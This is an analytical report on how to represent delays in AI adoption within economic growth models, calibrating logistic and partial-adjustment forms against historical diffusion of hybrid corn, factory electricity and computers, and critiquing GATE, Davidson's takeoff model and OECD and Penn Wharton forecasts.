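# Setting adoption-lag parameters in AI growth models from the history of technology diffusion

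## What an adoption lag is and why AI growth models need one

An adoption lag is the number of years between a technology's invention and its adoption in a given country or by a given group of people or firms. Economists have measured such lags for technologies such as railways, telephones, electricity, steelmaking and computers, and have mostly found them long and very uneven. *Innovation and Diffusion* (Hall, 2004) quotes the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg, who was struck by how slowly inventions spread and how widely their speeds differed.

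These numbers matter for AI because growth models of it assume immediate adoption unless the modeler adds a delay. A growth model is a set of equations that relates an economy's output to its labor, capital and technology. In the AI versions, investment buys computing power, computing power determines which work tasks AI can do, and output rises as AI does them. In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), for instance, computing power directly determines the share of tasks that can be automated. Such a model includes time for building the hardware and doing the research, but none for adopting the result. As soon as a system can draft a contract, every law firm that would gain from using it for that does so. A modeler who doubts this has to choose the length of the delay, and AI's history is too short to determine that number alone.

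The delay is already visible, and it varies by field. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, coding assistants spread widely among software developers within one to four years of release. Diagnostic systems that match doctors in research settings often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and the training of physicians. Forecasters who ignore the delay also end up arguing when they don't actually disagree. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) points out that a researcher who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right, because the researcher is predicting when the capability will arrive and the economist is predicting when its effects will follow.

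### Four intervals under one name

People use "the lag" for at least four different periods, and an accurate number for one can be badly wrong for another. Hybrid corn, a higher-yielding seed that replaced open-pollinated varieties on American farms, went through all four. The dates below come from *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960).

| Interval | Start and end | Hybrid corn |
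|---|---|---|
| Development | Invention to first usable product | 1918, the year of the "double cross" breeding method, to the early 1930s |
| Arrival | First usable product to first use in a given country or region | Early 1930s to 1936 in parts of Iowa, and to after 1948 in parts of Alabama and Georgia |
| Spread | First use to widespread use | From 1936 in parts of Iowa; nearly complete across most of the Corn Belt by 1959 |
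| Payoff | Widespread use to measured productivity | Close to nil: hybrids yielded some 15–20% more on the same land |

An adoption lag ends when a technology arrives in a place, but it can start either when development begins or when the first usable product appears. For the slowest parts of Alabama, the lag is more than thirty years from the first starting point and at least fifteen or so from the second. Anyone borrowing a historical lag has to know which starting point its author used. The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimate lags of this kind across countries, and *An Intensive Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Mestieri, 2010) defines the lag as the time between a technology becoming available and its introduction in a country. This does not measure how long the country then took to put the technology to general use.

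Griliches attributed the Alabama date mostly to seed suppliers rather than to cautious farmers. Breeders had to develop a separate hybrid for each locality, to suit its growing season and pests, and good hybrids for the South began to appear only in the mid-1940s. Seed companies went first to the districts with the most corn to plant. Griliches assumed that seed became available in commercial quantities in the year a district planted 10% of its corn acreage with hybrids. The dates from this rule have a rank correlation of 0.93 with the years in which hybrids first clearly beat the old varieties in local yield trials. The diagnostic systems above also work already, but somebody still has to adapt them to each place before anyone there can choose them.

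Corn has an unusually short payoff interval. A farmer who planted the seed got the extra bushels at the next harvest, without rebuilding the farm. Factory electrification is the usual counterexample. Sarma and colleagues put the productivity gains across American manufacturing two to four decades after first adoption, a span that includes the spread of electric power as well as the payoff interval. A modeler who fits a curve to the spread and then adds thirty years for productivity counts the years of spread twice.

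### The diffusion curve

A diffusion curve plots the share of potential users who have adopted a technology against time. It usually looks like a stretched S, rising slowly at first, fastest around the middle, and then flattening as few non-users remain. In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) introduced economists to the practice of fitting a formula to such curves. He fitted one to the data for each state and crop-reporting district, which reduced each area's records to three numbers: when the curve started, how steep it was and where it leveled off.

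The formula he used, still the usual one, is the logistic:

a(t) = K / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

Here a(t) is the share of potential users who have adopted by date t. The ceiling K is the share at which adoption levels off, and the midpoint t0 is the date when adoption reaches half the ceiling. The speed k sets how steep the curve is. While adoption is rare, the share grows by a factor of about exp(k) each year. It rises fastest at the midpoint, at a rate of kK/4 a year.

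It is easier to picture k as the 10–90 time, the number of years a curve takes to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. Setting a(t) to 0.1K gives t = t0 − ln(9)/k, and setting it to 0.9K gives t = t0 + ln(9)/k. The 10–90 time is the difference, 2 ln(9)/k, or about 4.39/k.

If k = 0.44 and the ceiling is 80% of firms, the 10–90 time is 4.39/0.44, or ten years. Five years before the midpoint, 8% of firms have adopted; at the midpoint, 40% have; and five years after it, 72% have. Adoption rises fastest at the midpoint, by 8.8 percentage points a year. Ten years before the midpoint, about 1% of firms have adopted, which would be hard to distinguish from zero in most surveys. A logistic curve never reaches zero, so it has no natural starting date, and joining it to an adoption lag requires choosing a threshold, as Griliches did with his 10%.

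This arithmetic fits his own scale for speed, on which a slope of 1.00 meant that a district took four years to go from 12% to 88% of its acreage, and a slope of 0.5 meant that it took eight. The curves were steepest in Iowa and its surroundings and flattest in parts of the Southeast and the Mississippi Delta.

Ceilings varied as much as speeds. In 1959 Griliches expected hybrid corn to level off at 70–80% of corn acreage in the South. It had already leveled off at 30–60% in the western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas, because the seed was not profitable on dry land with poor and erratic yields. He also warned that better hybrids or a better market for corn would raise the ceiling. A fixed ceiling is therefore probably the hardest part of the formula to justify for a technology that improves as quickly as AI.

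### Why adoption follows an S

Griliches used the logistic curve in 1957 because it fit the data, and he offered no theory for it. Economists have since proposed two main explanations, which have different implications for applying one technology's adoption speed to another.

In an epidemic model, what holds people back is that they have not yet heard of the technology or do not yet trust it. Hall and Khan (2003) explain that an S-curve then appears even if everyone has the same tastes and the price never moves. Each person learns from a neighbor who already uses the thing, so adoption speeds up as users multiply and slows once few non-users remain. Edwin Mansfield, who studied the spread of industrial innovations, gave this a mathematical form in 1961. As David (2003), in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth*, sets it out, if a share P of the population has adopted and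 people meet at random, the chance that a meeting brings a user together with a non-user is proportional to P(1 − P). If a fraction n of the newly informed go on to adopt, then

dP/dt = nP(1 − P)

The right-hand side is about 0.01n when 1% of people have adopted, 0.25n when half have, and about 0.01n again when 99% have. The solution is the logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 and a speed of n.

Probit models, also known as rank models, assume that everybody knows about the technology from the start but some stand to gain more than others. Suppose a machine has a fixed price and saves money in proportion to the size of the farm. At first only the few largest farms can justify buying it. As the price falls, it becomes worthwhile for the many mid-sized farms, and then for the few smallest. The number of adopters follows an S-curve, even though nobody was slow or misinformed. David took this approach,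 and he criticized the hybrid corn study for overlooking the fixed costs that can make an innovation not worth buying for small users.

Hall adds that even a well-informed firm that expects to gain from adopting has a reason to delay, because it can adopt later instead of now. The firm must invest much of the money and time, especially the time spent learning, at the start and cannot recover them, while the benefits are uncertain. It can therefore benefit from waiting to see how others fare.

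Both explanations produce an S-shaped curve, so the shape alone does not show which is at work. If the epidemic account is right, the speed k describes how fast people learn from each other, and a value taken from computers might work for AI if people still learn at about the same rate. If the probit account is right, k reflects how fast the technology got cheaper or better, so a value taken from computers would be too low for AI if AI's price falls faster than theirs did, and fitting the curve more carefully would not reveal the error.

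The corn evidence points more to profit than to learning, but it doesn't rule learning out. Yield per acre and corn acreage per farm, which together set how much a farmer stood to gain, accounted for a large part of the regional differences in how fast adoption spread. Griliches combined the two explanations, arguing that a large advantage attracts people more strongly and also takes less time to notice. Griliches (1998), in *Introduction to "R&D and Productivity"*, later wrote that he had not been entirely happy with the logistic, a curve driven only by the passage of time. In an appendix to his thesis he had tried making adoption depend directly on profitability, and in later work on fertilizer he treated growing use as a delayed response to a falling price.

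### How many use it, and how much

A technology's extensive margin is the share of people, firms or countries that use it at all, and its intensive margin is how much each adopter uses it. The Iowa records show why the two need separate treatment. Almost no farmer planted all his corn with hybrid seed the first time he tried it, and most planted a small plot and waited to see the results. The share of farmers who had tried hybrids was therefore well above the share of acreage planted with them, and a model that used the first in place of the second would have predicted the increase in corn output too early.

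*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo) reports that a logistic curve describes the share of adopters well, but that a measure which also includes how intensively they use the technology typically doesn't follow one within a country. National statistics often combine the two. Vietnam, for example, reached the 1980 American level of personal computers per head in 1994, fourteen years later, but we can't tell from that figure alone whether it had few owners or few machines per owner.

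Comin and Mestieri use "extensive margin" for the delay before a technology enters a country, while in GATE it means the share of tasks that AI can do. In this report it always means the share of potential users who have adopted a technology.

For a growth model the quantity of interest is a share of tasks. The automatable share is the share of work tasks that AI could do at a given date, and the deployed share is the share that it does in practice. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), a macroeconomic model of rapid AI adoption, links the two with a logistic curve for the fraction of automatable tasks that firms actually automate. The difference, on that account, comes from the cost of checking the output, from legal liability and from the work of fitting AI into existing operations. In its simplest form:

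deployed share = a(t) × automatable share

If AI could do 40% of tasks and firms have automated a quarter of those, the deployed share is 10%. A model without the delay would use the full 40%, and if gains were proportional to tasks automated, it would overstate them fourfold. However, a(t) in this equation is a fraction of tasks, while most adoption data count users. In those data, a firm where one employee consults a chatbot once a week and a firm that has automated its whole billing department both count as adopters. Calculating the deployed share therefore requires both the share of firms that have adopted AI and the share of tasks those firms have automated.

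### Calibration and estimation

Estimating a parameter means fitting it to data with a statistical procedure that also gives a margin of error. Griliches estimated his speeds and starting dates from annual acreage records, and Fink and colleagues estimate adoption lags by regression on 31 technologies in 139 countries. Calibrating a model means choosing its parameters so that it reproduces a few observed numbers, called calibration targets. Epoch AI, for example, sets the share of tasks already automated at the start of a GATE run so that the model's spending on computing, as a share of world output, matches the actual figure.

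Calibration needs far less data, which makes it attractive for a technology only a few years into its spread, but the fit does not show when the data are too thin. Suppose two surveys, two years apart, find that 20% and then 40% of firms use AI. With a ceiling of 80%, the logistic curve through both points has k = 0.55 and a 10–90 time of eight years. With a ceiling of 100%, k is 0.49 and the 10–90 time is nine years. Both curves fit the surveys exactly, but ten years after the first survey, adoption is 79% of firms with the lower ceiling and 97% with the higher one. The ceiling therefore has to come from other evidence, such as the record of an older technology.

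## Choosing how delay enters the model

A modeler can write the delay in AI adoption into the equations in at least five ways, and the choice of form can matter as much as the length of the delay. With the same average wait of five years and the same progress in AI, AI is in use for 8% of automatable tasks at a given date under one of the forms below and 29% under another.

From here on, f is the automatable share and a is the deployed share, both as fractions of all work tasks. The previous section used a(t) for a share of users. The ratio s = a/f is the fraction of automatable tasks that AI does in practice.

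| Form | Equation | What the modeler has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | gain(t) = long-run gain × s(t) | A long-run gain and a diffusion curve |
| Fixed delay | a(t) = f(t − D) | A lag of D years and a path for f |
| Partial adjustment | da/dt = λ(f − a) | An adjustment rate λ and a path for f |
| Logistic with a moving ceiling | da/dt = k·a·(1 − a/f) | A speed k, a starting value for a and a path for f |
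| Adjustment costs on capital | spending = x + c·x²/(2M) | A cost parameter c, in years, from investment data |

In the last row, M is the existing stock of capital and x is the amount that firms add to it in a year.

### A multiplier on the long-run gain

The simplest method is to estimate how much AI would add to productivity if everyone who could profit from it used it, then multiply by the fraction of that use that has happened so far. The OECD and the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, both forecast this way.

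Both start from a framework that the economist Daron Acemoglu published in 2024. As Arnon, in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, sets it out, the long-run percentage change in total factor productivity (output per unit of labor and capital combined) is

share of GDP in affected tasks × percentage cost saving on those tasks

If AI cuts the cost of tasks that make up 10% of GDP by 15%, the economy can produce the same output with 1.5% fewer resources. The share of GDP in affected tasks, here 10%, is the share exposed to AI times the fraction of exposed tasks worth automating. The cost saving, here 15%, is the saving on labor times labor's share of the income from those tasks.

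Arnon's Penn Wharton forecast, published in September 2025, multiplies the result by an adoption rate for each year. Arnon puts 40% of labor income in exposed tasks, twice Acemoglu's figure, although both used the same classification, which sorts tasks into bands by how much of the work AI could do. Acemoglu took the 50–90% band's score of 0.5 to mean that AI could do exactly half the work, and left the band out. Arnon counts it at 70%. He assumes that 23% of exposed tasks will eventually be worth automating, which brings the affected share to just under 10% of GDP. He also assumes that AI saves 25% of the labor cost on those tasks. Over the coming decades, he lets the affected share grow to about 15% of GDP and the savings to about 40% of labor cost. Multiplying these gives 6%, and a labor share of around 60% would reduce that to roughly his final answer.

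Arnon derives the adoption rate from a common curve for the spread of personal computers, the internet, cloud computing and smartphones, extended to 35 years after launch. He forecasts that AI will add 0.01 percentage points to productivity growth in 2025, 0.09 in 2027 and 0.18 in 2030. The contribution peaks at about 0.2 points in 2032 and falls to about 0.1 by the end of the 2030s. Productivity is 1.5% higher by 2035, nearly 3% higher by 2055 and 3.7% higher by 2075. The contribution to growth rises and then falls mostly because of the form of the equation. Adoption sets the level of productivity, so growth follows the slope of the adoption curve, which is steepest in the middle and then flattens.

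*Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, OECD, 2024) multiplies three numbers for each industry: a 30% productivity gain on tasks done with AI, the share of the industry's tasks exposed to AI, and the adoption rate after ten years. The low adoption rate, 23%, is the one electricity had reached after ten years, and the high rate, 40%, comes from computers and the internet. The paper then puts the results through a model of the whole economy to account for the Baumol effect, in which industries that become more productive also become cheaper and shrink as a share of spending, so the economy gains less than the sum of the industry gains. It estimates that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth and 0.4 to 0.9 points to labor productivity growth.

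Adoption enters as a multiplier, so its effect is easy to isolate. Raising adoption from 23% to 40% would multiply the sum of the industry gains by 1.74, from 0.25 points to about 0.43. The high-adoption scenario also assumes more capable AI, with more tasks exposed, so the published range combines the effects of faster adoption and better technology.

In 2025 Filippucci, Gal and colleagues extended the exercise to the G7 countries, basing slow adoption on electricity, medium adoption on computers and the internet, and fast adoption on mobile phones. Across the three scenarios, adoption in 2034 ranges from 30% to about 60% of firms in the United States, Canada, Britain and Germany, and from 15% to 50% in France, Italy and Japan. Labor productivity grows by an extra 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points a year in the slow scenario, 0.5 to 1 in the medium scenario and 0.8 to 1.3 in the fast scenario.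 Again, the medium and fast scenarios assume both more capable AI and faster adoption.

#### Two meanings of 23%

The number 23% appears in both the OECD and Penn Wharton forecasts but measures different things. In the OECD forecast, it is a diffusion outcome, the share of firms using AI ten years after the technology became usable, and that share keeps rising afterward. In the Penn Wharton forecast, it is the fraction of exposed tasks that would be cost-effective to automate, which Arnon takes from a 2024 study by Svanberg and colleagues. This fraction is a ceiling, and his adoption curve determines how quickly the economy approaches it.

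The two forecasts differ widely when both are expressed as a share of exposed tasks. In the OECD's low scenario, AI does 23% of exposed tasks after ten years. Arnon's four earlier technologies had reached 40–50% of workers after ten years. If generative AI spreads as quickly, it will be doing 40–50% of the 23% of exposed tasks that Penn Wharton counts as worth automating. That is about 10% of exposed tasks, or somewhat more if the share worth automating has risen in the meantime. A modeler who mistook the OECD's 23% for a ceiling would cap adoption at a level that electricity exceeded. One who mistook Penn Wharton's 23% for a ten-year adoption rate, and also applied it as a ceiling, would get 5%.

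#### Where the multiplier fails

The multiplier delays firms' adoption of AI, but not adopters' use of it for new tasks. Suppose 40% of firms have adopted AI, and a new model doubles the automatable share of tasks from 20% to 40%. The deployed share then jumps from 8% to 16% on the day of release, because in the equation every adopter uses every new capability immediately. That may be close to the truth for a chatbot whose interface stays the same when the model improves. It is much less plausible for a hospital that uses AI to write letters and would need new approvals and procedures before using it to read scans.

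The units also don't match. Arnon defines his adoption rate over tasks that AI can profitably automate, but the curves behind it count workers, firms and industries. In the G7 extension, Filippucci and colleagues say they want the share of firms using AI for all exposed tasks, but settle for the share using it in core business functions. This measure excludes occasional use but still counts a firm with one automated function as a full adopter.

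The multiplier is also flawed in a model where growth funds further AI progress. Higher output buys more computing power, which raises the automatable share. Multiplying the final output by an adoption rate leaves this loop running as if everyone had already adopted AI. I would therefore keep the multiplier for forecasts like those of the OECD and Penn Wharton, in which AI's capabilities are set outside the model and change slowly.

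### A fixed delay

With a fixed delay, the deployed share simply repeats the automatable share D years later:

a(t) = f(t − D)

This form needs little data, since D is a single number and economists have estimated adoption lags for many countries. The estimates by Fink and colleagues and by Comin and Mestieri are the obvious source. But those lags end when a technology arrives in a country, so a D based on them leaves out the years the technology then takes to spread there. The form suits a model of several countries in which a poorer one follows the leader's path some years behind.

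A fixed delay of D years works badly within a country because it makes everyone wait the same amount of time. If generative AI could do nothing before ChatGPT came out in 2022 and D is ten years, the model implies that nobody uses it until 2032. Yet Arnon cites a survey in which 26.4% of American workers used it at work in the second half of 2024. A shorter D avoids the contradiction only by making the whole economy, including slow firms, follow the frontier closely.

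The fixed delay also becomes very severe when AI improves quickly. Suppose f grows exponentially at rate g, so that f(t) = f(0)·exp(gt). Then

s = f(t − D)/f(t) = exp(−gD)

If g = 0.5 (the automatable share doubles every 1.4 years) and D = 5, the automated share is exp(−2.5), or 8%, of the automatable share. The other 92% became automatable less than five years ago, so under this equation, no one can be using it yet.

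### Partial adjustment

Partial adjustment closes a constant fraction of the gap between what AI could do and what it does:

da/dt = λ(f − a)

Partial adjustment is a mixture of fixed delays of different lengths. Each task starts waiting on the day AI becomes able to do it, and in any short period every waiting task has the same chance of being automated, at a rate of λ a year. The average wait is 1/λ years, but some tasks are automated almost at once and a few wait for decades.

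If f stops moving, the gap shrinks in proportion to exp(−λt). With λ = 0.2, 18% of it closes in the first year, 63% within five years and 86% within ten. Deployment goes from 10% to 90% of the ceiling in ln(9)/λ years, or 11 years when λ = 0.2. A logistic curve takes 2·ln(9)/k years to cover the same range, so the equivalent adjustment rate is half the published logistic speed. Using k as λ would make adoption twice as fast by this measure.

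#### When f grows linearly

Suppose f(t) = f(0) + bt, so that AI becomes able to do a further b of all tasks each year. Try a solution in which the deployed share rises at the same pace but stays a constant distance h below:

a(t) = f(t) − h

The left side of the adjustment equation is then b and the right side is λh, so h = b/λ. Substituting back,

a(t) = f(0) + b(t − 1/λ) = f(t − 1/λ)

The deployed share equals the automatable share, f, from 1/λ years earlier. If deployment starts at any other level, the difference shrinks in proportion to exp(−λt), so the lag settles at 1/λ regardless of the starting level. If f rises by 4 percentage points a year and λ = 0.2, deployment settles five years, or 20 percentage points, behind f.

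#### When f grows exponentially

Now suppose f grows at rate g, and look for a solution in which AI does a constant fraction s of the automatable tasks, so that a = s·f. Since a grows at rate g too, da/dt = g·s·f. Setting this equal to λ(f − s·f) and dividing by f gives

g·s = λ(1 − s), so s = λ/(λ + g)

To turn this into a lag of L years, find how long ago f was as low as a is today. That requires exp(−gL) = λ/(λ + g), and therefore

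L = ln(1 + g/λ)/g

With λ = 0.2 and g = 0.5, s = 0.2/0.7, or 29%, and L = ln(3.5)/0.5, or 2.5 years. The measured lag is shorter than the average wait for a task, which is still five years, because when the stock of automatable tasks grows fast, the deployed ones are mostly those that happened to have short waits.

Even with a constant λ, no single adoption lag describes the whole path of deployment, because the automatable share of tasks stops growing when it reaches 100%. If that share starts at 5% and grows at g = 0.5, it reaches 100% in about six years. AI is then doing 29% of all tasks, provided deployment has been following at its settled ratio to the automatable share. The remaining gap closes at λ = 0.2, so deployment takes almost ten more years to reach 90%. The lag between the automatable share reaching a given level and deployment reaching it is 2.5 years at 20%, 3.2 years at 50%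 and about ten years at 90%.

#### What λ needs, and where it fails

Rearranging the equation gives λ = (da/dt)/(f − a), so a modeler needs the level and growth of the deployed share and an estimate of the automatable share. That estimate is the weak point, since Acemoglu and Arnon get exposure figures of 20% and 40% from different readings of the same classification of tasks. Suppose AI's share of work rose from 4% to 6% over a year. With Acemoglu's figure as f, λ is about 0.13 and the average wait is seven and a half years. With Arnon's, λ is about 0.06 and the average wait is more than seventeen years.

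Partial adjustment also has no slow start. If the ceiling, f, is fixed, adoption rises fastest on the first day, whereas Griliches found that adoption of hybrid corn started slowly. An S-shape can still appear if f itself rises slowly at first. The form also doesn't limit how fast adoption can respond to a jump in f. If AI became able to do everything tomorrow, λ = 0.2 would imply that it went from doing no work to doing 18% of all work within a year. A modeler who finds that implausible needs a form in which early adoption is slow because few people have experience of the technology.

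### A logistic curve with a moving ceiling

The logistic curve of the previous section has a fixed ceiling. Replacing that ceiling with the automatable share gives

da/dt = k·a·(1 − a/f)

When deployment is far below f, it grows at a rate of about k per year, regardless of how much AI could do. When it is close to f, the equation behaves like partial adjustment with λ = k. The factor a on the right-hand side means that new use comes from existing use, so this form suits the epidemic account, in which people learn from those who have already adopted.

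Partial adjustment and the logistic respond very differently to a sudden advance in AI. With λ = 0.2 for partial adjustment and k = 0.4 for the logistic, both take eleven years to go from 10% to 90% of a fixed ceiling. In an economy where AI does 15% of tasks and could do 20%, the deployed share rises by 1 percentage point a year under partial adjustment and by 1.5 points under the logistic. If a new AI model then raises the automatable share to 80%, the rate jumps to 13 points a year under partial adjustment but to just under 5 under the logistic, where growth also depends on the number of experienced users, which the advance does not immediately change.

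The difference becomes starker if f keeps growing exponentially. Writing the equation in terms of s = a/f gives

ds/dt = s·(k(1 − s) − g)

If k is larger than g, the deployed fraction settles at s = 1 − g/k, where the bracket is zero. If k is smaller than g, the bracket is negative for every positive s, so deployment keeps falling further behind for as long as the exponential growth lasts. For example, with k = 0.4 and g = 0.5, the deployed share grows at a rate of at most 0.4 a year, while the automatable share grows at 0.5. Under partial adjustment with the same 10–90 time, the deployed fraction settles at 29%.

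Besides k and a path for f, the logistic needs a starting value above zero, since a deployed share of zero never grows. Early surveys measure that value poorly, and the error lasts. Starting from 1% of tasks instead of 2% delays the early part of the curve by ln(2)/k years, or 1.7 years with k = 0.4. It is also unclear whether the logistic's speed limit should apply to AI at all. A firm that has used a chatbot for three years does not have to learn about AI from other firms when a better model comes out, but it may have to learn from them how to hand a whole process over to AI. I think partial adjustment is the better default for firms that already use AI, and the logistic is the better default for first use.

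### Why a measured lag cannot simply be carried over

Historians of technology usually report lags in years, but those years can't go straight into an AI model because they depend on how fast the technology was improving as well as on how fast people adopted it. The table gives the deployed fraction s and the lag in years at which each form of delay settles, for different growth rates of the automatable share.

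| Growth rate g | Doubling time of f | Partial adjustment, λ = 0.2 | Logistic, k = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 35 years | 91%, 4.8 years | 95%, 2.6 years |
| 0.1 | 6.9 years | 67%, 4.1 years | 75%, 2.9 years |
| 0.2 | 3.5 years | 50%, 3.5 years | 50%, 3.5 years |
| 0.5 | 1.4 years | 29%, 2.5 years | Never settles |

Adopters behave the same way in every row of a column, but the lag changes from row to row, rising in one column and falling in the other. A lag measured on a slowly changing technology is too long for AI under partial adjustment and too short under the logistic.

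Suppose a historian finds a ten-year lag for a technology whose range of uses grew at 3% a year, so that about 74% of its potential was in use at any time. Suppose also that AI's automatable share grows at g = 0.5. If the ten years carry over to AI as a fixed delay, exp(−5), or 0.7%, of its potential is in use. If the ratio carries over instead, 74% is in use. In a partial-adjustment model, the historical record implies an adjustment rate of λ = 0.086, which puts 15% of AI's potential in use and gives a lag of 3.8 years. Compared with that 15%, the fixed-delay figure is too low by a factor of about twenty and the fixed-ratio figure is too high by a factor of five.

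A modeler can therefore hope to carry over only λ or k, which describes the adopters, and even that is an assumption. If higher profits draw people in faster, as Griliches found for corn, a more valuable technology will have a higher λ. But the value of waiting, which Hall points out, lowers λ, because a firm that expects a much better model next year has a reason not to rebuild its workflow around this one.

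### Adjustment costs on capital

Many growth models already contain a friction that slows things down, and a reader could easily mistake it for an adoption lag. Adjustment costs make it more expensive to build up capital quickly. In the common quadratic version, firms that want to add x to a stock M within a year have to spend

x + c·x²/(2M)

The second term is the extra cost of installing capital quickly. With c = 1 year, adding 10% to the stock in a year costs 5% more than the list price, and doubling the stock in a year costs 50% more. If a unit of installed capital is worth q times its list price, firms keep adding until the cost of the last unit, 1 + c·x/M, equals q. They add a fraction (q − 1)/c of the existing stock each year, which is half the stock when q = 1.5 and c = 1.

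This delay shrinks as the reward grows, because a firm can spend more to adjust faster. Its parameters come from investment records and construction times, which don't measure how long a law firm takes to trust a machine with a contract. A modeler could treat retrained staff and redesigned procedures as another kind of capital with its own adjustment cost, but would then need a value for the cost parameter c, which adoption curves don't supply directly.

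#### GATE

Epoch AI uses the quadratic form for ordinary capital in GATE, with c set to one year. For computing hardware it uses a steeper version. If firms add a fraction z of the existing stock in a year, they spend

((1 + c·z)^χ − 1)/(χ·c)

times the list-price value of that stock. By default c is two years and the exponent χ is 4. Epoch AI based the two years on chip factories, which take 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production. On these settings, adding half the existing stock of hardware in a year costs 3.75 times its list price, and adding the whole stock again costs ten times.

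These costs slow the supply of computing power but don't slow its users. In GATE, the share of tasks that can be automated rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, until it reaches 100%. AI can take over a task as soon as the task falls within that share. Only a shortage of computing power to run the AI can delay this, and the model's imaginary planner allocates computing power wherever it is most useful.

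Epoch AI's list of the model's limitations omits adoption by users. It covers technological progress outside AI, training data, the movement of workers between jobs, competition among AI firms, the creation of new tasks and the treatment of algorithms as a single quantity. The closest item is regulation that could restrict the automation of occupations such as lawyers and judges, which Epoch AI names as a possible addition. The documentation also describes three optional add-ons, for investors' uncertainty, workers who cannot change tasks and research whose benefits go to others, but none of them adds a delay in adoption by users.

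Potlogea and Ho (2025), who co-authored GATE, acknowledge in *AI and explosive growth redux* that skeptics had criticized the model for not explicitly including the diffusion of technology into the economy. They also define full automation as the point where AI can perform every task, whether or not it does. This distinction affects how to read the results. On the default settings, the world economy can grow by more than 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks, and the model projects 23% growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. With all three add-ons, growth is still 12% a year when 40% of tasks are automated. If partial adjustment applied with λ = 0.2 and g = 0.5, an automatable share of 30% would mean a deployed share of under 9%.

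Potlogea and Ho raise a fair objection to repairs of this kind. The more bottlenecks a modeler adds to make the results less extreme, the more the modeler seems to be forcing the model to give the answer they wanted. The objection is weaker if the modeler sets λ from adoption data before anyone sees the resulting growth rate.

GATE's automation curve also determines which of the lag formulas applies. Because f follows the logarithm of compute, exponential growth in compute gives linear growth in f. On the default settings, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds roughly 15 percentage points. If compute grew tenfold every two years, f would go from 10% to about 86% in ten years. With λ = 0.2 and the deployed share also starting at 10%, the deployed share would reach about 53% by then, and the lag would be approaching its limit of five years. A modeler who used the 2.5-year lag from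 the exponential case would underestimate that limit by half.

#### Davidson's takeoff model

An earlier model, presented in Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), also ignores lags between developing and deploying AI, a limitation he lists at the outset. Davidson estimated how many years would pass between AI that could "readily" automate a fifth of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. The median across his simulations was about three years, with a tenth of the simulations giving less than 0.8 years and a tenth giving more than 12.5.

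In Davidson's definition of the automatable share, "readily" means that organizations would find it profitable to adapt their workflows to AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. A task can therefore enter the share up to a year before even an organization that prioritizes this has AI doing it. Other organizations take longer, and the definition doesn't specify how much longer.

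Davidson adjusted the simulated results by eye to allow for what the model left out, including lags in training and deployment and the chance of sudden jumps in capability. His median stayed at three years, but his 90th percentile rose from 12.5 years to 20. The adjusted figures still describe when AI could readily do the work. The fuller *Takeoff speeds report* separates this "capabilities takeoff" from an "impact takeoff", measured for instance by the years between 5% and 20% economic growth. It warns that its impact measures leave out various possible delays.

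That report also describes two ways AI's economic impact could advance at a different speed from its capabilities. Regulation and safety concerns might keep capable AI out of the economy and then ease over decades, making the impact slower than the capabilities. Or delays might get shorter as AI becomes more advanced, so that the impact starts late and then arrives faster than the capabilities did. In the partial adjustment equation, the second case corresponds to a λ that rises over time, so a constant λ cannot represent it.

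Adding user delay to either model takes one change to the output equations, so that AI works only on the deployed share a instead of the automatable share f. Output then rises later, so less money goes into computing power and f itself grows more slowly. A multiplier misses this feedback. Davidson's model also needs a second adjustment rate, because it treats research on AI software and hardware separately from the rest of the economy. AI developers are the first users of their own systems and have strong reasons to adopt them quickly. Applying one λ to both would probably slow AI research too much, or the rest of the economy too little.

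## Fitting curves to electricity, computers and the internet

Electric motors took about thirty years to go from 10% to 90% of their eventual share of the power in American factories. Computers took about as long to spread among American workers, assuming that only 60% of workers would eventually use one. With a ceiling of 100%, the same survey answers give 69 years. A modeler who uses a historical adoption speed therefore needs to know what its author counted and what ceiling the author assumed.

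### Turning shares into a speed

A rearrangement turns the logistic curve into a straight line, which is much easier to fit. Dividing the share that has adopted by the share still to come gives

a/(K − a) = exp(k(t − t0))

and taking logarithms gives

ln(a/(K − a)) = k(t − t0)

The left side is the log-odds of adoption. If adoption follows a logistic curve, the log-odds plotted against the date form a straight line, which has slope k and crosses zero at the midpoint t0. The procedure is then:

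1. Choose a unit, such as homes, firms, workers or horsepower, and find the share that had adopted at several dates.
2. Choose a ceiling K above the highest share observed.
3. Convert each share to log-odds.
4. Fit a straight line by least squares and read off its slope, k.
5. Divide 4.39 by k to get the 10–90 time.

These steps don't use the technology's launch date, so changing it affects neither the slope nor the midpoint. The date matters a great deal, though, when measuring how far a technology had spread ten years after launch.

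Log-odds also exaggerate small errors near the ceiling. Suppose a survey finds 55.5% of workers using computers when the true figure is 56.5%. With a ceiling of 60%, this one-point error shifts the log-odds by 0.27, or about two years of growth at the speed fitted below. The shift is only 0.04 with a ceiling of 100%.

### Electric power in factories

Paul David, an economic historian, made factory electrification the standard comparison for computers with his 1990 paper *The Dynamo & the Computer*. The underlying data are census counts of horsepower. Devine's 1982 paper *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* used them to separate machinery run by electric motors from machinery driven directly by steam engines, water wheels and other engines. The log-odds in the last column assume a ceiling of 100%.

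| Year | Electric motors (thousand hp) | Direct drive (thousand hp) | Electric share | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 16 | 5,832 | 0.3% | −5.90 |
| 1899 | 475 | 9,378 | 4.8% | −2.98 |
| 1909 | 4,582 | 13,981 | 24.7% | −1.12 |
| 1919 | 15,612 | 13,782 | 53.1% | 0.12 |
| 1929 | 33,844 | 9,314 | 78.4% | 1.29 |
| 1939 | 44,827 | 7,228 | 86.1% | 1.82 |

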